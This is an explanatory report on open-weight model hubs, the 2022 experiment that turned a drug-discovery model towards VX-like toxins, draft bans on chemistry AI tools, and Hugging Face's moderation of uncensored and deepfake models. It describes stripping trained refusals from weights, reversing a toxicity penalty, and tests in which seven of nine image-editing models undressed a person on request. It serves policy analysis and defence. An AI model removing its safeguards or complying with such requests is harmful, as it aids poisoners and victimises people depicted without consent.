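# Open-weight model repositories and the practical limits of banning AI tools for harmful chemistry

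## Open weights, model hubs and the points where a ban could act

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, often billions of them, and anyone who has them needs only ordinary software to run the model. The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's computers. Users reach the model over the internet, and the provider can monitor what they do with it and cut them off. Governments and companies that want to keep AI from helping people make poisons or chemical weapons have to deal with both kinds of model. A government can ban a hosted tool by giving an order to its provider, but banning an open-weight tool means dealing with files that people in many countries may already have. The largest public collection of such files now holds more than three million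 models.

People often call these models "open source". *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of which open language models people use, treats "open-weight" as the more precise term because it covers any published set of weights, regardless of the licence or how little the developer discloses.

### From training to re-upload

Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba published in August 2026, illustrates how open-weight models are usually made. The "27B" means that it has 27 billion weights, which are numbers set during training. The developer runs a vast quantity of text through the model on specialised chips and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The trained refusals, together with any filters that screen questions and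 answers while the model runs, are the model's safeguards.

A developer publishes an open-weight model by uploading its files to a model hub, a public website where anyone can upload and download models. On Hugging Face, the largest hub, each model has its own repository, a folder that keeps a history of its changes, and usually a model card that describes the model's limitations and biases. Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes there in its first month, a record for the site according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

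From then on, anyone can copy the folder. At two bytes per weight, 27 billion weights fill about 54 gigabytes. Compressed to half a byte each, they fill about 14 gigabytes, and a good home computer can run them offline, so neither Alibaba nor the hub receives the user's prompts.

The user can also change the model. Fine-tuning trains it further on new examples, merging combines its weights with those of another model, and quantisation stores each weight less precisely to shrink the file. Each produces a derivative that the user can upload under a new name. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into the weights, and they call a derivative with its refusals deliberately removed an uncensored model.

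Much of the copying is done by redistributors, accounts that republish other people's models, usually compressed to run on ordinary computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the hub's mid-year report, counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into one popular format for home use, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published 54. That count is second-hand, but download logs also show a large role for redistributors. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Among models created in the last year of that period, one redistributor, lmstudio-community, drew 16.4% of all downloads, while DeepSeek, the Chinese company that ranked highest among original developers, drew 9.6%. An order addressed only to original developers would not cover lmstudio-community, the largest source of those downloads.

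The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can still withdraw access after release. On 12 June 2026, a United States export order required Anthropic, an American developer, to stop serving its Claude Fable 5 model to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not determine users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, as @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) recounts from a report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. No order could have disabled copies of the model on users' own machines.

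The division is less clear in practice because other companies host open-weight models too. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, open-weight models handled about a third of the text in late 2025 and more than half by mid-2026, according to the same article. Many people therefore use open-weight models through a company that could monitor them. But they do so for convenience, and someone who wants to avoid monitoring can download the files instead.

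### Two kinds of chemistry tool

"AI tool for harmful chemistry" could mean two different things. The first is a specialised model that works on molecules directly. Some of these models propose new structures, and others score a structure for a property, such as how well it dissolves, how strongly it binds to a protein in the body or how toxic it is likely to be. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) listed drug discovery and molecular dynamics, the simulation of how molecules move, among the growing scientific uses of open models and datasets. Specialised models typically take in a structure and output a structure or a number, which means little to a person without training in chemistry. A proposed molecule may also be impossible to make.

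General language models, the kind behind chatbots, can answer chemistry questions because their training text included textbooks, papers and web pages on the subject. Governments worry that these models could help people with less expertise, for example by giving a patient explanation or answering the follow-up questions that a book cannot. Much of that information is already in libraries and search engines, so the usual measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models, books and search engines.

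A ban faces different problems with specialised chemistry models and with language models. Specialised models are dual use, meaning that the same function serves legitimate and harmful ends. Chemists score molecules for toxicity so that they can discard the toxic ones, and a rule against this function would affect drug research first. Training a scoring model to refuse harmful requests would also help little, because it receives no written request that would reveal what the user wants. A language model does receive such requests and can refuse them, at least while its safeguards are in place. But chemistry is a small part of what it does, so banning the model would remove a general-purpose product, and banning only the chemistry would rely on those safeguards. A language model can also operate specialised software for a user, which makes the two kinds harder to separate.

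### What three million models amount to

Hugging Face, an American company, says in its documentation that its hub hosts "over 3M models". The total has grown quickly. Longpre and colleagues worked with 1.88 million models in August 2025, and theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, reports growth from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, or roughly 2,500 models a day.

This count is of repositories, each of which might hold a language model with a trillion weights, a small program that sorts photographs, an abandoned experiment, or the tenth compressed copy of something already there. Lambert and Brand's list, which aims to include every prominent open language model since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, has about 1,500 entries.

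Derivatives make up much of the difference, and there seems to be no agreed way to count them. For Qwen alone, Hugging Face gave more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. Constellation Research, quoting the mid-year report, gives 151,448, with 180 to 210 added each day. 凤凰网 put the figure above 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, as Business Standard reported in *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (2026). Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a tag that names the parent model. Longpre and colleagues hired people to trace the ancestry of the most popular models by hand, because the hub's records often lacked it. To enforce a rule that covers a named model "and its derivatives", an enforcer would need a complete list of those derivatives, and none exists.

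Downloads are far more concentrated than uploads. In mid-year figures cited by theCUBE Research, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories, about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

The published download figures are not fully consistent. In its spring report, Hugging Face said that about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads and that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The 49.6% looks like a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues, a team that included Hugging Face staff, got the same percentage by taking the top 200 models for each of 265 weeks, which yields 2,875 different models. The rise in the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads, from about half to 85.6% in the mid-year figures, is harder to explain. In August 2025 Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads.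 The mid-year figures put that number at only about 426,000, yet a model's lifetime total cannot fall. Presumably the two counts define a download differently. On either count, a small minority of models gets nearly all the downloads.

Lambert and Brand define a download as any request to the address that serves a model's files. One person or automated tool can generate several, according to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*. Longpre and colleagues, who count at most one download per user per day, give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, which fetches an old and tiny model every time its developers run their automatic tests. The effect is visible in the mid-year figures, in which one small model for text search drew 1.55 billion downloads in seven months and no model published in 2026 made the top 25, according to The AI Wire. Download counts can also understate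 use, because a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people from its own copy.

Three million is therefore a poor guide to the number of distinct models a regulator would have to consider, which is probably in the thousands. Although downloads are concentrated in a hub's 44,000 busiest repositories, inspecting only those could miss models that are useful for harmful chemistry. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs to download it only once, and a specialised chemistry model or an altered language model may well be in a repository that hardly anyone visits.

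Open-weight models also circulate outside Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand note that meaningful traffic can flow through ModelScope, a Chinese hub that Alibaba runs, without appearing in their counts. Alibaba also distributes Qwen through its own cloud service. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Stanford figure of more than five million AI-related projects by late 2025 on GitHub, the main website for sharing software. Because weights are files, people can also pass them on by file-sharing or on a disk.

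### Five points of control

A ban on AI tools for harmful chemistry could apply at five stages, called points of control, and would have to do something different at each.

- Training. A ban here would have to keep the dangerous ability out of the model, either by making developers leave hazardous material out of the training data or by forbidding them to train certain models at all. Success would carry over to every copy, although later fine-tuning can add material back. Inspectors would need to see the data, and developers disclose less of it than they did: models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Many specialised models are also small enough for a university group to train, so the inspectors would have a great many doors to knock on.

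- Release. The developer would have to test a finished model and withhold the weights if it failed. This is the last moment at which one party controls every copy, and a mistake is permanent. The rule would have to bind every capable developer, including foreign ones, and Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year before its spring report.

- Hosting. Hubs would have to find the forbidden model among some 2,500 additions a day, recognise it under other names, and do so quickly: interest in an open model peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average, by a study that Hugging Face cites. Other hubs, abroad as well, would have to follow. Companies that run models for customers are easier to regulate, since they can refuse requests and close accounts, but their customers have somewhere else to go. Mozilla found that after at least eight jurisdictions restricted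 hosted services, companies barred the services and went on running the same kind of model on their own machines, as @IT reports in a passage on the spread of Chinese models.

- Use. A legislature could make it a crime to seek or apply AI help for harmful chemistry, whichever model the person used. Such a law needs no list of models. It does need evidence, and a model running offline leaves none with any provider, so investigators would depend on informants, suspicious purchases or a seized computer. They would often come late.

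- Materials. A harmful recipe hurts nobody until somebody obtains the ingredients and equipment. Rules at this stage would have to make suppliers check their customers, report odd orders and refuse some sales, and would have to allow for chemicals that industry buys by the tonne for ordinary purposes. They work in the same way whether the buyer learned from an uncensored model, a hosted chatbot or a library book.

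## The 2022 experiment that turned a drug-discovery model towards poisons

The best-known case of an AI model designing poisons was a demonstration by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American firm that designs medicines. In 2020 Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the firm to tell a Swiss conference how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The laboratory helps to run the conference every two years to assess whether new science affects the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Sean Ekins, the firm's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist there, worked on software that predicts toxicity but had not thought about its misuse. They decided to test the possibility on their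 own model.

The firm's software generates molecular structures and uses scoring models to predict how strongly each molecule will act on a chosen target in the body and how toxic it will be. It normally rewards target activity and penalises toxicity, and the generator shifts its next proposals towards structures that scored well. For the conference, the team changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity and steered the search towards compounds resembling VX, a nerve agent developed as a weapon.

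In under six hours on an ordinary 2015 desktop computer, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX, as well as other known chemical weapons that the team identified by checking the structures against public databases. Many of the remaining molecules were new, and the scoring models rated many of these as more toxic than VX.

Urbina told Scientific American that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The company had already used the same software to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body as VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. Ekins and Urbina wrote up the experiment with Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their commentary in March 2022, and the team briefed the White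 House's science office on it.

### What the run established

The experiment showed that a model built for medicine can be redirected towards poisons with very little work, and that the redirected search is productive. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, also identifies the ease of redirection as the hazard and notes that nobody has made or tested the structures the search produced.

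The reappearance of VX is the best evidence that the search found anything real. The training data did not include VX or the other nerve agents that the search produced, and the team had not entered the structure of VX. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins treats the rediscovery as validation and as the point to stop. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds, though, because the team had directed the search towards compounds like VX. They expected the method to work for other classes of poison with small adjustments, but they did not report trying it.

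The claim that many of the new molecules are more toxic than VX is much less well supported. The toxicity scores came from a model trained mainly on pesticides, pollutants and drugs. When the team compared the properties of the new molecules with those of these compounds, the two groups were quite separate. The team presented this as a surprise, but it is also a reason to doubt the scores, since a statistical model is usually least reliable on cases unlike its training examples. The figure of 40,000 needs similar care, because it counts predictions that passed a threshold, and a different threshold would have given a different figure.

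The team did not check whether anyone could produce the new molecules either. They could have added software that estimates this, but they chose not to narrow the list down. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had demonstrated a potential threat. The decision was defensible, but it means that nobody can tell from this experiment how many of the candidates could be made.

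Later accounts omitted or misreported much of this. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a news item from Lentzos's own university, described the output as 40,000 molecules "that were highly toxic", although their toxicity was only predicted. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) said the model had suggested 40,000 "new possible biochemical weapons", although the 40,000 included weapons that were decades old. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, also described all 40,000 as new. It said the reversed model looked for molecules with a high lethal dose, but a high lethal dose means that a substance is less poisonous.

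### Does a list of candidates help anyone?

Most of the chemists and arms-control specialists who replied accepted that the experiment worked, but they disagreed about whether its output would bring an attacker closer to a weapon.

Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a blog for the journal *Science*, doubted that an attacker would need a new compound when known ones would do. Lisa Jarvis quotes him in a Bloomberg column that ran in The Japan Times, *Confronting AI's potential to create new chemical weapons* (2022), and judges the immediate risk to be minimal. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, by Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), called the experiment a wake-up call but noted that traditional agents are easier to produce than new ones and that a new chemical used as a weapon would still count as a chemical weapon under the existing treaty.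 Their assessment carries some extra weight because it came from Spiez Laboratory, which had issued the original invitation, and because Invernizzi co-wrote both papers.

The computational scientist von Csefalvay was harsher in *A different shade of grey* (2022). He thought everyone who designs drugs by computer already knew that a model trained to avoid toxicity could be made to seek it, and he estimated that doing so would take a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. But he thought the chance of an AI-designed agent ever posing more than a theoretical threat was very low, because a usable weapon needs many properties besides toxicity and no model could reliably predict whether a candidate was feasible to manufacture. He also saw little demand for new nerve agents, because the old ones are already so lethal and existing antidotes would probably work on both.

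Chris Bassil argues in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* that if AI alone has not delivered miracle drugs, it probably will not deliver apocalyptic poisons soon, because the same obstacles of stability, raw materials and manufacturing stand in the way. The comparison is only partly fair. The manufacturing obstacles apply to both, but many promising drugs fail because they harm patients, which would not stop a poisoner.

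Elana Fertig, a specialist in quantitative cancer research at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the development of weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, replied in the same article that past programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theoretical possibilities into working weapons. She thought regulation would be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help make weapons. That is hard to show, because the most direct test would be to make the poison.

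Most of the new evidence since 2022 is medical. Jarvis was reassured that AI had not yet proved good at inventing drugs. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by March 2026 several AI-designed drugs had reached Phase II trials, the stage at which doctors first look for a benefit in patients. The report comes from a group of scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that oversees the treaty. They conclude that publicly available prediction tools reduce the knowledge and resources people need to find harmful chemicals. However, they cite only the 2022 experiment, and no newer test, to show that drug-safety models can be used this way. Better drug design also doesn't answer Lowe's objection that an attacker doesn't need a new design.

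This kind of model seems to add little risk for now. It probably adds the least when used by people without training, who could not judge the output or act on it, and somewhat more when used by a state or a well-funded group with its own chemists. These users could also build their own model.

### Withheld details and proposed controls

The team left the details of their method out of the published paper, although the reviewers saw them. Ekins writes that the team had been careful from the start and that the journal and its reviewers then asked for further cuts. The company has never released the molecules, though Ekins says people emailed to ask for them. It had also not licensed the software to anyone at that point.

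Withholding can protect the list of molecules and the details of the method, but not the idea, which can be stated in one sentence. The team acknowledged this limit when they wrote that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

Their main proposal for the wider field was to control access. Developers would host a model instead of publishing it, and let outsiders query it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Code and data would be available on request. Ekins suggested to Scientific American that the API could limit who used the model and how many molecules they generated, and could return only molecules with low predicted toxicity. Users might first have to join a waiting list while the developer checked their credentials. King's College London lists the other recommendations: a hotline for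 reporting anyone who designs toxic molecules for non-medical ends, better ethics training for science and computing students, discussion at scientific conferences, and statements of a project's wider impact in funding applications.

Jarvis reports a related suggestion from Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that some models might be better as "open access", which anyone may use, than as "open source", which anyone may also change. This would have stopped an outside user from doing what Ekins and Urbina did, because reversing a model's selection criterion means altering the software. But their company already kept its model private. The generator was built on open software and the data were public, so another group could assemble something similar without the company's help. Requiring future developers to host their models would not remove those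 components from circulation.

Von Csefalvay thought controls of this sort would stop only the weak, because a determined adversary with scientists and a laboratory would get round them. That is a poor objection by itself, since many worthwhile laws stop mainly the weak, but it is stronger when combined with the point about expertise. An access check would most easily stop the people who could do least with a list of unfamiliar molecules, and legitimate researchers would have to pass it too.

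The softer measures also drew criticism. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that governing such risks takes more than good intentions and better training, and requires attention to the social settings in which scientists work. The experiment supports both sides of that argument. Ekins and Urbina had good intentions throughout, but they thought about misuse only after an invitation from arms-control specialists, and they then held back.

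The OPCW's advisers have since proposed similar measures, short of a ban, for companies that sell AI tools for planning how to make molecules. They suggest verifying users, filtering out attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. They also want the organisation's staff to keep a list of vendors, with special attention to tools that the public can use without verification, and to approach those vendors about the risks.

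### Two attempts at a definition

A legislature that wanted a ban would have to define which tools it covered, and the 2022 experiment shows why that is difficult. The medical and harmful versions of the company's system used the same software and could share their data and most of their weights. The difference was in how they used toxicity predictions, so an inspector who compared their files might find them almost identical. A ban on all toxicity prediction would take a safety tool away from drug designers.

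Suppose the first draft of a law is based on capability and bans distributing any model that can identify or propose chemicals highly toxic to people. A second draft is based on purpose and bans making, adapting or distributing a model in order to harm people with chemicals. The table applies both drafts to some likely cases.

| Case | Ban by capability | Ban by purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's ordinary drug-design model | Banned | Allowed |
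| The same model after the reversal in 2022 | Banned | Allowed, if the court looks at the team's wish to warn; otherwise doubtful |
| A toxicity predictor in a drug-safety laboratory | Banned | Allowed |
| A tool that the OPCW uses to anticipate new weapons | Banned | Allowed |
| A molecule generator published without any toxicity scoring | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A drug-design model that a would-be poisoner has downloaded | Banned, along with everyone else's copy | Allowed when published; the poisoner breaks the law on adapting it |

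The capability draft has the advantage that someone can test whether a tool falls under it without knowing anything about the user, but it bans many legitimate tools. These include models that predict toxicity and other properties of chemicals related to known weapons, which the OPCW's own advisers want its staff to explore so that the organisation can prepare for threats that do not exist yet. The draft also misses components such as a generator that does not account for toxicity, which a user can pair with a separate scoring model. A law that covered every component that could contribute would apply to a large part of computational chemistry.

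Drafters could try to narrow the capability that a ban covers. For biological models, Pannu, Cicero and Inglesby, in *Dual-Use Capabilities of Concern of Biological AI Models* (2025), list dangerous abilities and propose tests for models that would significantly help with the gravest kinds of misuse. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) also favours a narrow scope, because trying to control a vast swath of AI research would probably do more harm than good. The paper would also let regulators revise the definition as the technology changes. The OPCW's advisers think that tests like those proposed for biological models might suit chemistry tools.

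Such a test would be awkward to apply to a model like the company's. The model normally steers away from toxic molecules, so it might pass, but it would fail if the examiner reversed that preference. Most competent drug-design models presumably would too, so the test might measure little more than how good a model is at chemistry. Running it would also produce a new list of suspected poisons that the examiner would have to keep secret. A regulator could exempt approved laboratories and companies, but that would be a licensing system, which is incompatible with publishing the weights openly.

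The purpose draft avoids most of these mistakes. It does not restrict drug companies, and its approach resembles that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW oversees and which treats toxic chemicals largely according to their intended use. But it needs careful wording for defensive work, because the immediate aim of the 2022 run was to find highly toxic molecules and only the reason behind it was benign. If the law applied to the immediate aim, it would ban both the 2022 warning and the OPCW's planned work. Applying it to the ultimate aim instead would protect both, but an offender could then claim to be doing research too.

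The larger weakness is that a model's weights contain no record of its user's purpose. The OPCW's advisers suggest some signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries and repeated, escalating requests about dangerous chemicals. A company that hosts a model can look for these, but the police get no such signs from a model running offline, which is the usual difficulty with rules on use.

A law could also require both elements and ban only capable models that someone distributes for a harmful purpose. That would spare nearly all legitimate work, but ordinary drug-design models would still circulate freely. Someone could download one, reverse its penalty for toxicity at home, and might never upload the result to a hub. Hub staff who receive a complaint about a chemistry model can examine its files, name and model card. They could enforce a purpose rule against an uploader who advertised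 a harmful aim, but would have little evidence against one who described the same model as a drug-safety tool.

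## Removing models from Hugging Face and what stays available

Hugging Face can remove a model from its site at any time, but people who have already downloaded the model keep working copies and can upload them again. The effect of a removal depends on how many copies exist, who publishes them and whether the company's staff know about them. Researchers and journalists have examined this for uncensored language models, tools that make sexual images of real people, and models advertised as hacking aids. Nobody seems to have done the same for chemistry tools, so the evidence applies to them only by analogy.

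### From complaint to removal

The hub's content policy forbids any sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, and content that reveals private information, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", as quoted by ConductAtlas. Uploaders must also act in advance to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate harmful material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

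Hugging Face also reserves the right to act against content outside the listed categories when new developments in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. The company could use this clause against a chemistry model that broke no specific rule, but it would have little guidance on when to do so. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* presents consent as the policy's central value, both for what users see and for how content represents people. Consent is a good test for a fake photograph of a real woman, but it doesn't help in judging a toxicity predictor, which doesn't represent anyone.

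A case normally begins when a user reports a repository. According to *Moderation*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation, the user opens a menu on the repository's page, chooses a reason (ethical, legal, not working, or other) and writes an explanation, which starts a public discussion. The uploader can answer there, and others can add what they know. This would be awkward for a dangerous chemistry model, because a useful complaint would reveal publicly what the model can do and where to find it. Hugging Face also accepts reports by email, which would suit such a case better.

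Staff then review the report. Hugging Face says in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that it weighs the tensions in each context and opens the discussion to staff and users. It also acknowledges that moderation gets harder as models become able to produce more kinds of content.

According to the clause that ConductAtlas quotes, staff who decide to act can ask the uploader to change the content, or they can unrank it, label it "Not For All Audiences", restrict interactions, disable or remove the content, or close the account. If users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face also considers asking the owner to make it private or putting it behind an access gate.

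These measures differ widely in how much they hinder someone who wants the model. Unranking removes the model from trending lists and feeds but leaves its page in place. The label adds a warning that visitors click through. Uploaders can add the label themselves, as ConductAtlas notes, but other users can only propose it for the owner to accept. A gate makes visitors accept conditions or wait for approval before they download. Disabling the repository stops new downloads from it.

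### The LLaMA leak of 2023

In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files were on a file-sharing network, where users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so there was no single host that Meta could ask to delete them. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites, including one to GitHub about a program that downloaded the weights. The files kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. That July, Meta released the next version for anyone to download.

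One way to get a model off Hugging Face is for the rights holder to email the company a copyright notice. If the model is removed, the uploader can file a counter-notice. The rights holder then has 14 US business days to begin legal action, or the model may go back up, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*. This would rarely help a government that wanted to remove a dangerous model, because only the rights holder can send the notice, and many developers license their models so that anyone may alter and republish them. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights at all, since a computer program sets the numbers rather than a person.

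### Originals, copies and three large redistributors

The LLaMA leak involved one set of files that many people wanted, whereas uncensored models are scattered across many repositories. The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). 10a Labs, an AI security firm, searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese. It also reviewed everything uploaded by 15 prolific producers. It found 17,727 candidates in total. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, then sorted these into categories and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

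The firm ended up with 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. The rest were 547 merged models and 178 datasets.

The originals and the copies mostly come from different people. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of those accounts produced only one. Copying is more concentrated, and the three largest redistributors published 4,205 copies (2,905, 936 and 364), about 52% of the total. The table shows what would remain of the 11,635 originals and copies if Hugging Face removed different groups of them.

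| What Hugging Face removes | Repositories left | Share of the 11,635 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 11,635 | 100% |
| Every original | 8,164 | 70% |
| All copies by the three largest redistributors | 7,430 | 64% |
| Every original and those redistributors' copies | 3,959 | 34% |

Acting against three redistributors would thus remove slightly more than acting against a thousand producers, and 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the system. Production is also somewhat concentrated, since 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. If Hugging Face removed the originals from those 22 accounts and the copies from the three redistributors, about 55% of the repositories would remain.

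The percentages are a poor measure of how many distinct models would disappear. A compressed copy contains much the same model as its original. If the originals stayed up, removing the three redistributors' copies might not make any model unavailable, and people would only have to find another copy or compress the model themselves. Removing the originals would eliminate the models that nobody had copied, but the average number of copies per original does not show how many of those there are. One producer's 192 originals have roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's average fewer than two.

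Neither removal would last unless the hub kept repeating it. Producers uploaded about 89 originals a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, when the work had become easier to automate. At the later rate, they would replace all 3,471 in just over ten months. The largest redistributor converts models at users' request through a partly automated process, and someone else could offer the same service under a new name.

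Removing whole accounts would also remove many unrelated models. The third-largest redistributor has published more than 26,000 models, only a few per cent of them uncensored. Closing that account to remove 364 copies would delete some 25,000 other models. Staff could delete the 364 individually, but they would need a reliable list and would have to keep it up to date.

The second-largest redistributor's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the firm had collected its data. The firm does not say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them. The account held 936 copies, or 8% of the 11,635 repositories. The firm writes that these models persist as copies elsewhere, but it does not say how many, so this looks like an inference from the general pattern. Searching for those 936 models would test persistence better than anything in the study.

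The other figures also have limitations. The firm searched only one hub, so it missed models on ModelScope and those shared privately. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand, and the firm did not estimate its error rate. Searching by keyword also favours models whose uploaders advertise what they have done. The 52% is a share of repositories, several of which may hold the same weights, so the three redistributors' share of downloads could be quite different.

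### Models that do not advertise themselves

To enforce a rule against uncensored models, a hub would also have to find the ones whose names don't give them away. Lin, Li and colleagues attempted this for Hugging Face in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025). They collected 17,104 language models and mapped which other models and datasets each one came from. They then trained a program on labelled examples to use these links to identify uncensored models. If someone had trained an already uncensored model further on a dataset of harmful answers, the result was probably uncensored too.

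The program classified about 99% of the labelled language models correctly, compared with 74% for a simple search for suspicious words. It labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 as uncensored. The team tested 84 of these with 55 harmful questions each, and the models answered 69% of the questions on average, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. This is fairly good evidence that a hub could do better than searching names. The method would still depend on uploaders disclosing a model's ancestry, which they could omit if they expected enforcement.

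The total of 11,598 is close to the 11,635 derived from 10a Labs' count, but this is mostly coincidence, because Lin and colleagues include models that never had any safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an early one that the French company Mistral released without moderation. A ban that used their definition would cover some models that are routinely used in language-model research.

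Of the 11,598 models, 1,916 (16.5%) carried the "Not For All Audiences" label. Uploaders can apply this label to their own models, and some makers of erotic role-play models presumably do, so Lin and colleagues' interpretation that Hugging Face had flagged these models for violating its policy is doubtful. The search would also have missed models that Hugging Face had already deleted, which is the strongest form of moderation, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often the company acts. Lin and colleagues say that Hugging Face does not try to stop people from publishing uncensored models and steps in only after a report.

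Lin and colleagues ruled out testing every language model on Hugging Face for their study because each takes at least ten minutes to install, and the hub then held some 700,000. At that rate, installation alone would have kept one computer busy for 13 years. Testing only new uploads would be a smaller job, since about 17 computers running around the clock could install the 2,500 or so that arrive each day. Large models take much longer and need expensive hardware, so the real figure would be higher, but cost alone does not seem to rule out routine testing.

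Testing whether a model can help with harmful chemistry would be harder than testing whether it refuses. Testing for refusals requires a list of harmful questions and a way to recognise a refusal. Judging whether the model's answers would help someone make a poison requires a chemist, and the company would have to keep the questions and correct answers secret.

### Sexual-imagery tools, which the policy plainly forbids

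Hugging Face's policy is unclear about uncensored language models, but it clearly bans tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent. Its handling of those tools therefore shows how well enforcement works when the rule is clear.

In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face after Civitai, a hub for image models, banned them under pressure from payment processors. Most of the models the reporters found are small add-on files that adjust an image model to depict a particular person. Such tools were already common. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) had earlier analysed data on thousands of downloadable model variants from the two hubs.

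A week after the first report, Transformer, a publication about AI, found the collection still online, including dozens of tools whose file names made their pornographic purpose clear. It sent Hugging Face a list of links. By 24 July the company had removed some but not all of the listed tools, according to an update to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. It had not closed the accounts of the most prolific uploaders, and a brief search of those accounts turned up many more such tools. A company spokeswoman said its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. She did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company was looking for it proactively.

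Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was hosting over a dozen tools for making fake nude images of public figures, including sitting members of Congress. Most of the accounts from the 2025 investigation still appeared to exist, though some or all of their content was gone. Hugging Face did not comment before publication.

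Both investigations suggest that enforcement is narrow. The company removed specific files after journalists sent it links to them, but was much slower to act against the accounts or check what else they contained. Reporters happened to be searching for these tools, and the file names made them easy to identify. A chemistry model with a nondescript name would probably attract no complaint.

In July 2026 the watchdog group AI Forensics examined Spaces, small applications that people run in a web browser on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. These are hosted tools, so the company could in principle control them much more closely than a download. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, report three tests that the group carried out:

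- The group collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked what they produced, and none checked users' requests.
- It asked nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph, using a single plain sentence. Seven complied.
- It put up its own image-editing Spaces for a week, logged what users asked for and returned only an error message. Of 1,081 requests, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

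The group regards the 73% as a minimum because it had not advertised its Spaces for sexual use. This is questionable, since the Spaces never worked, so a determined user might have tried several wordings, and the count removed only duplicates. Reading code with a language model can also produce mistakes, as the group says. But the second test was simple and used neither method, and seven out of nine is a poor result for the most prominent tools in their category.

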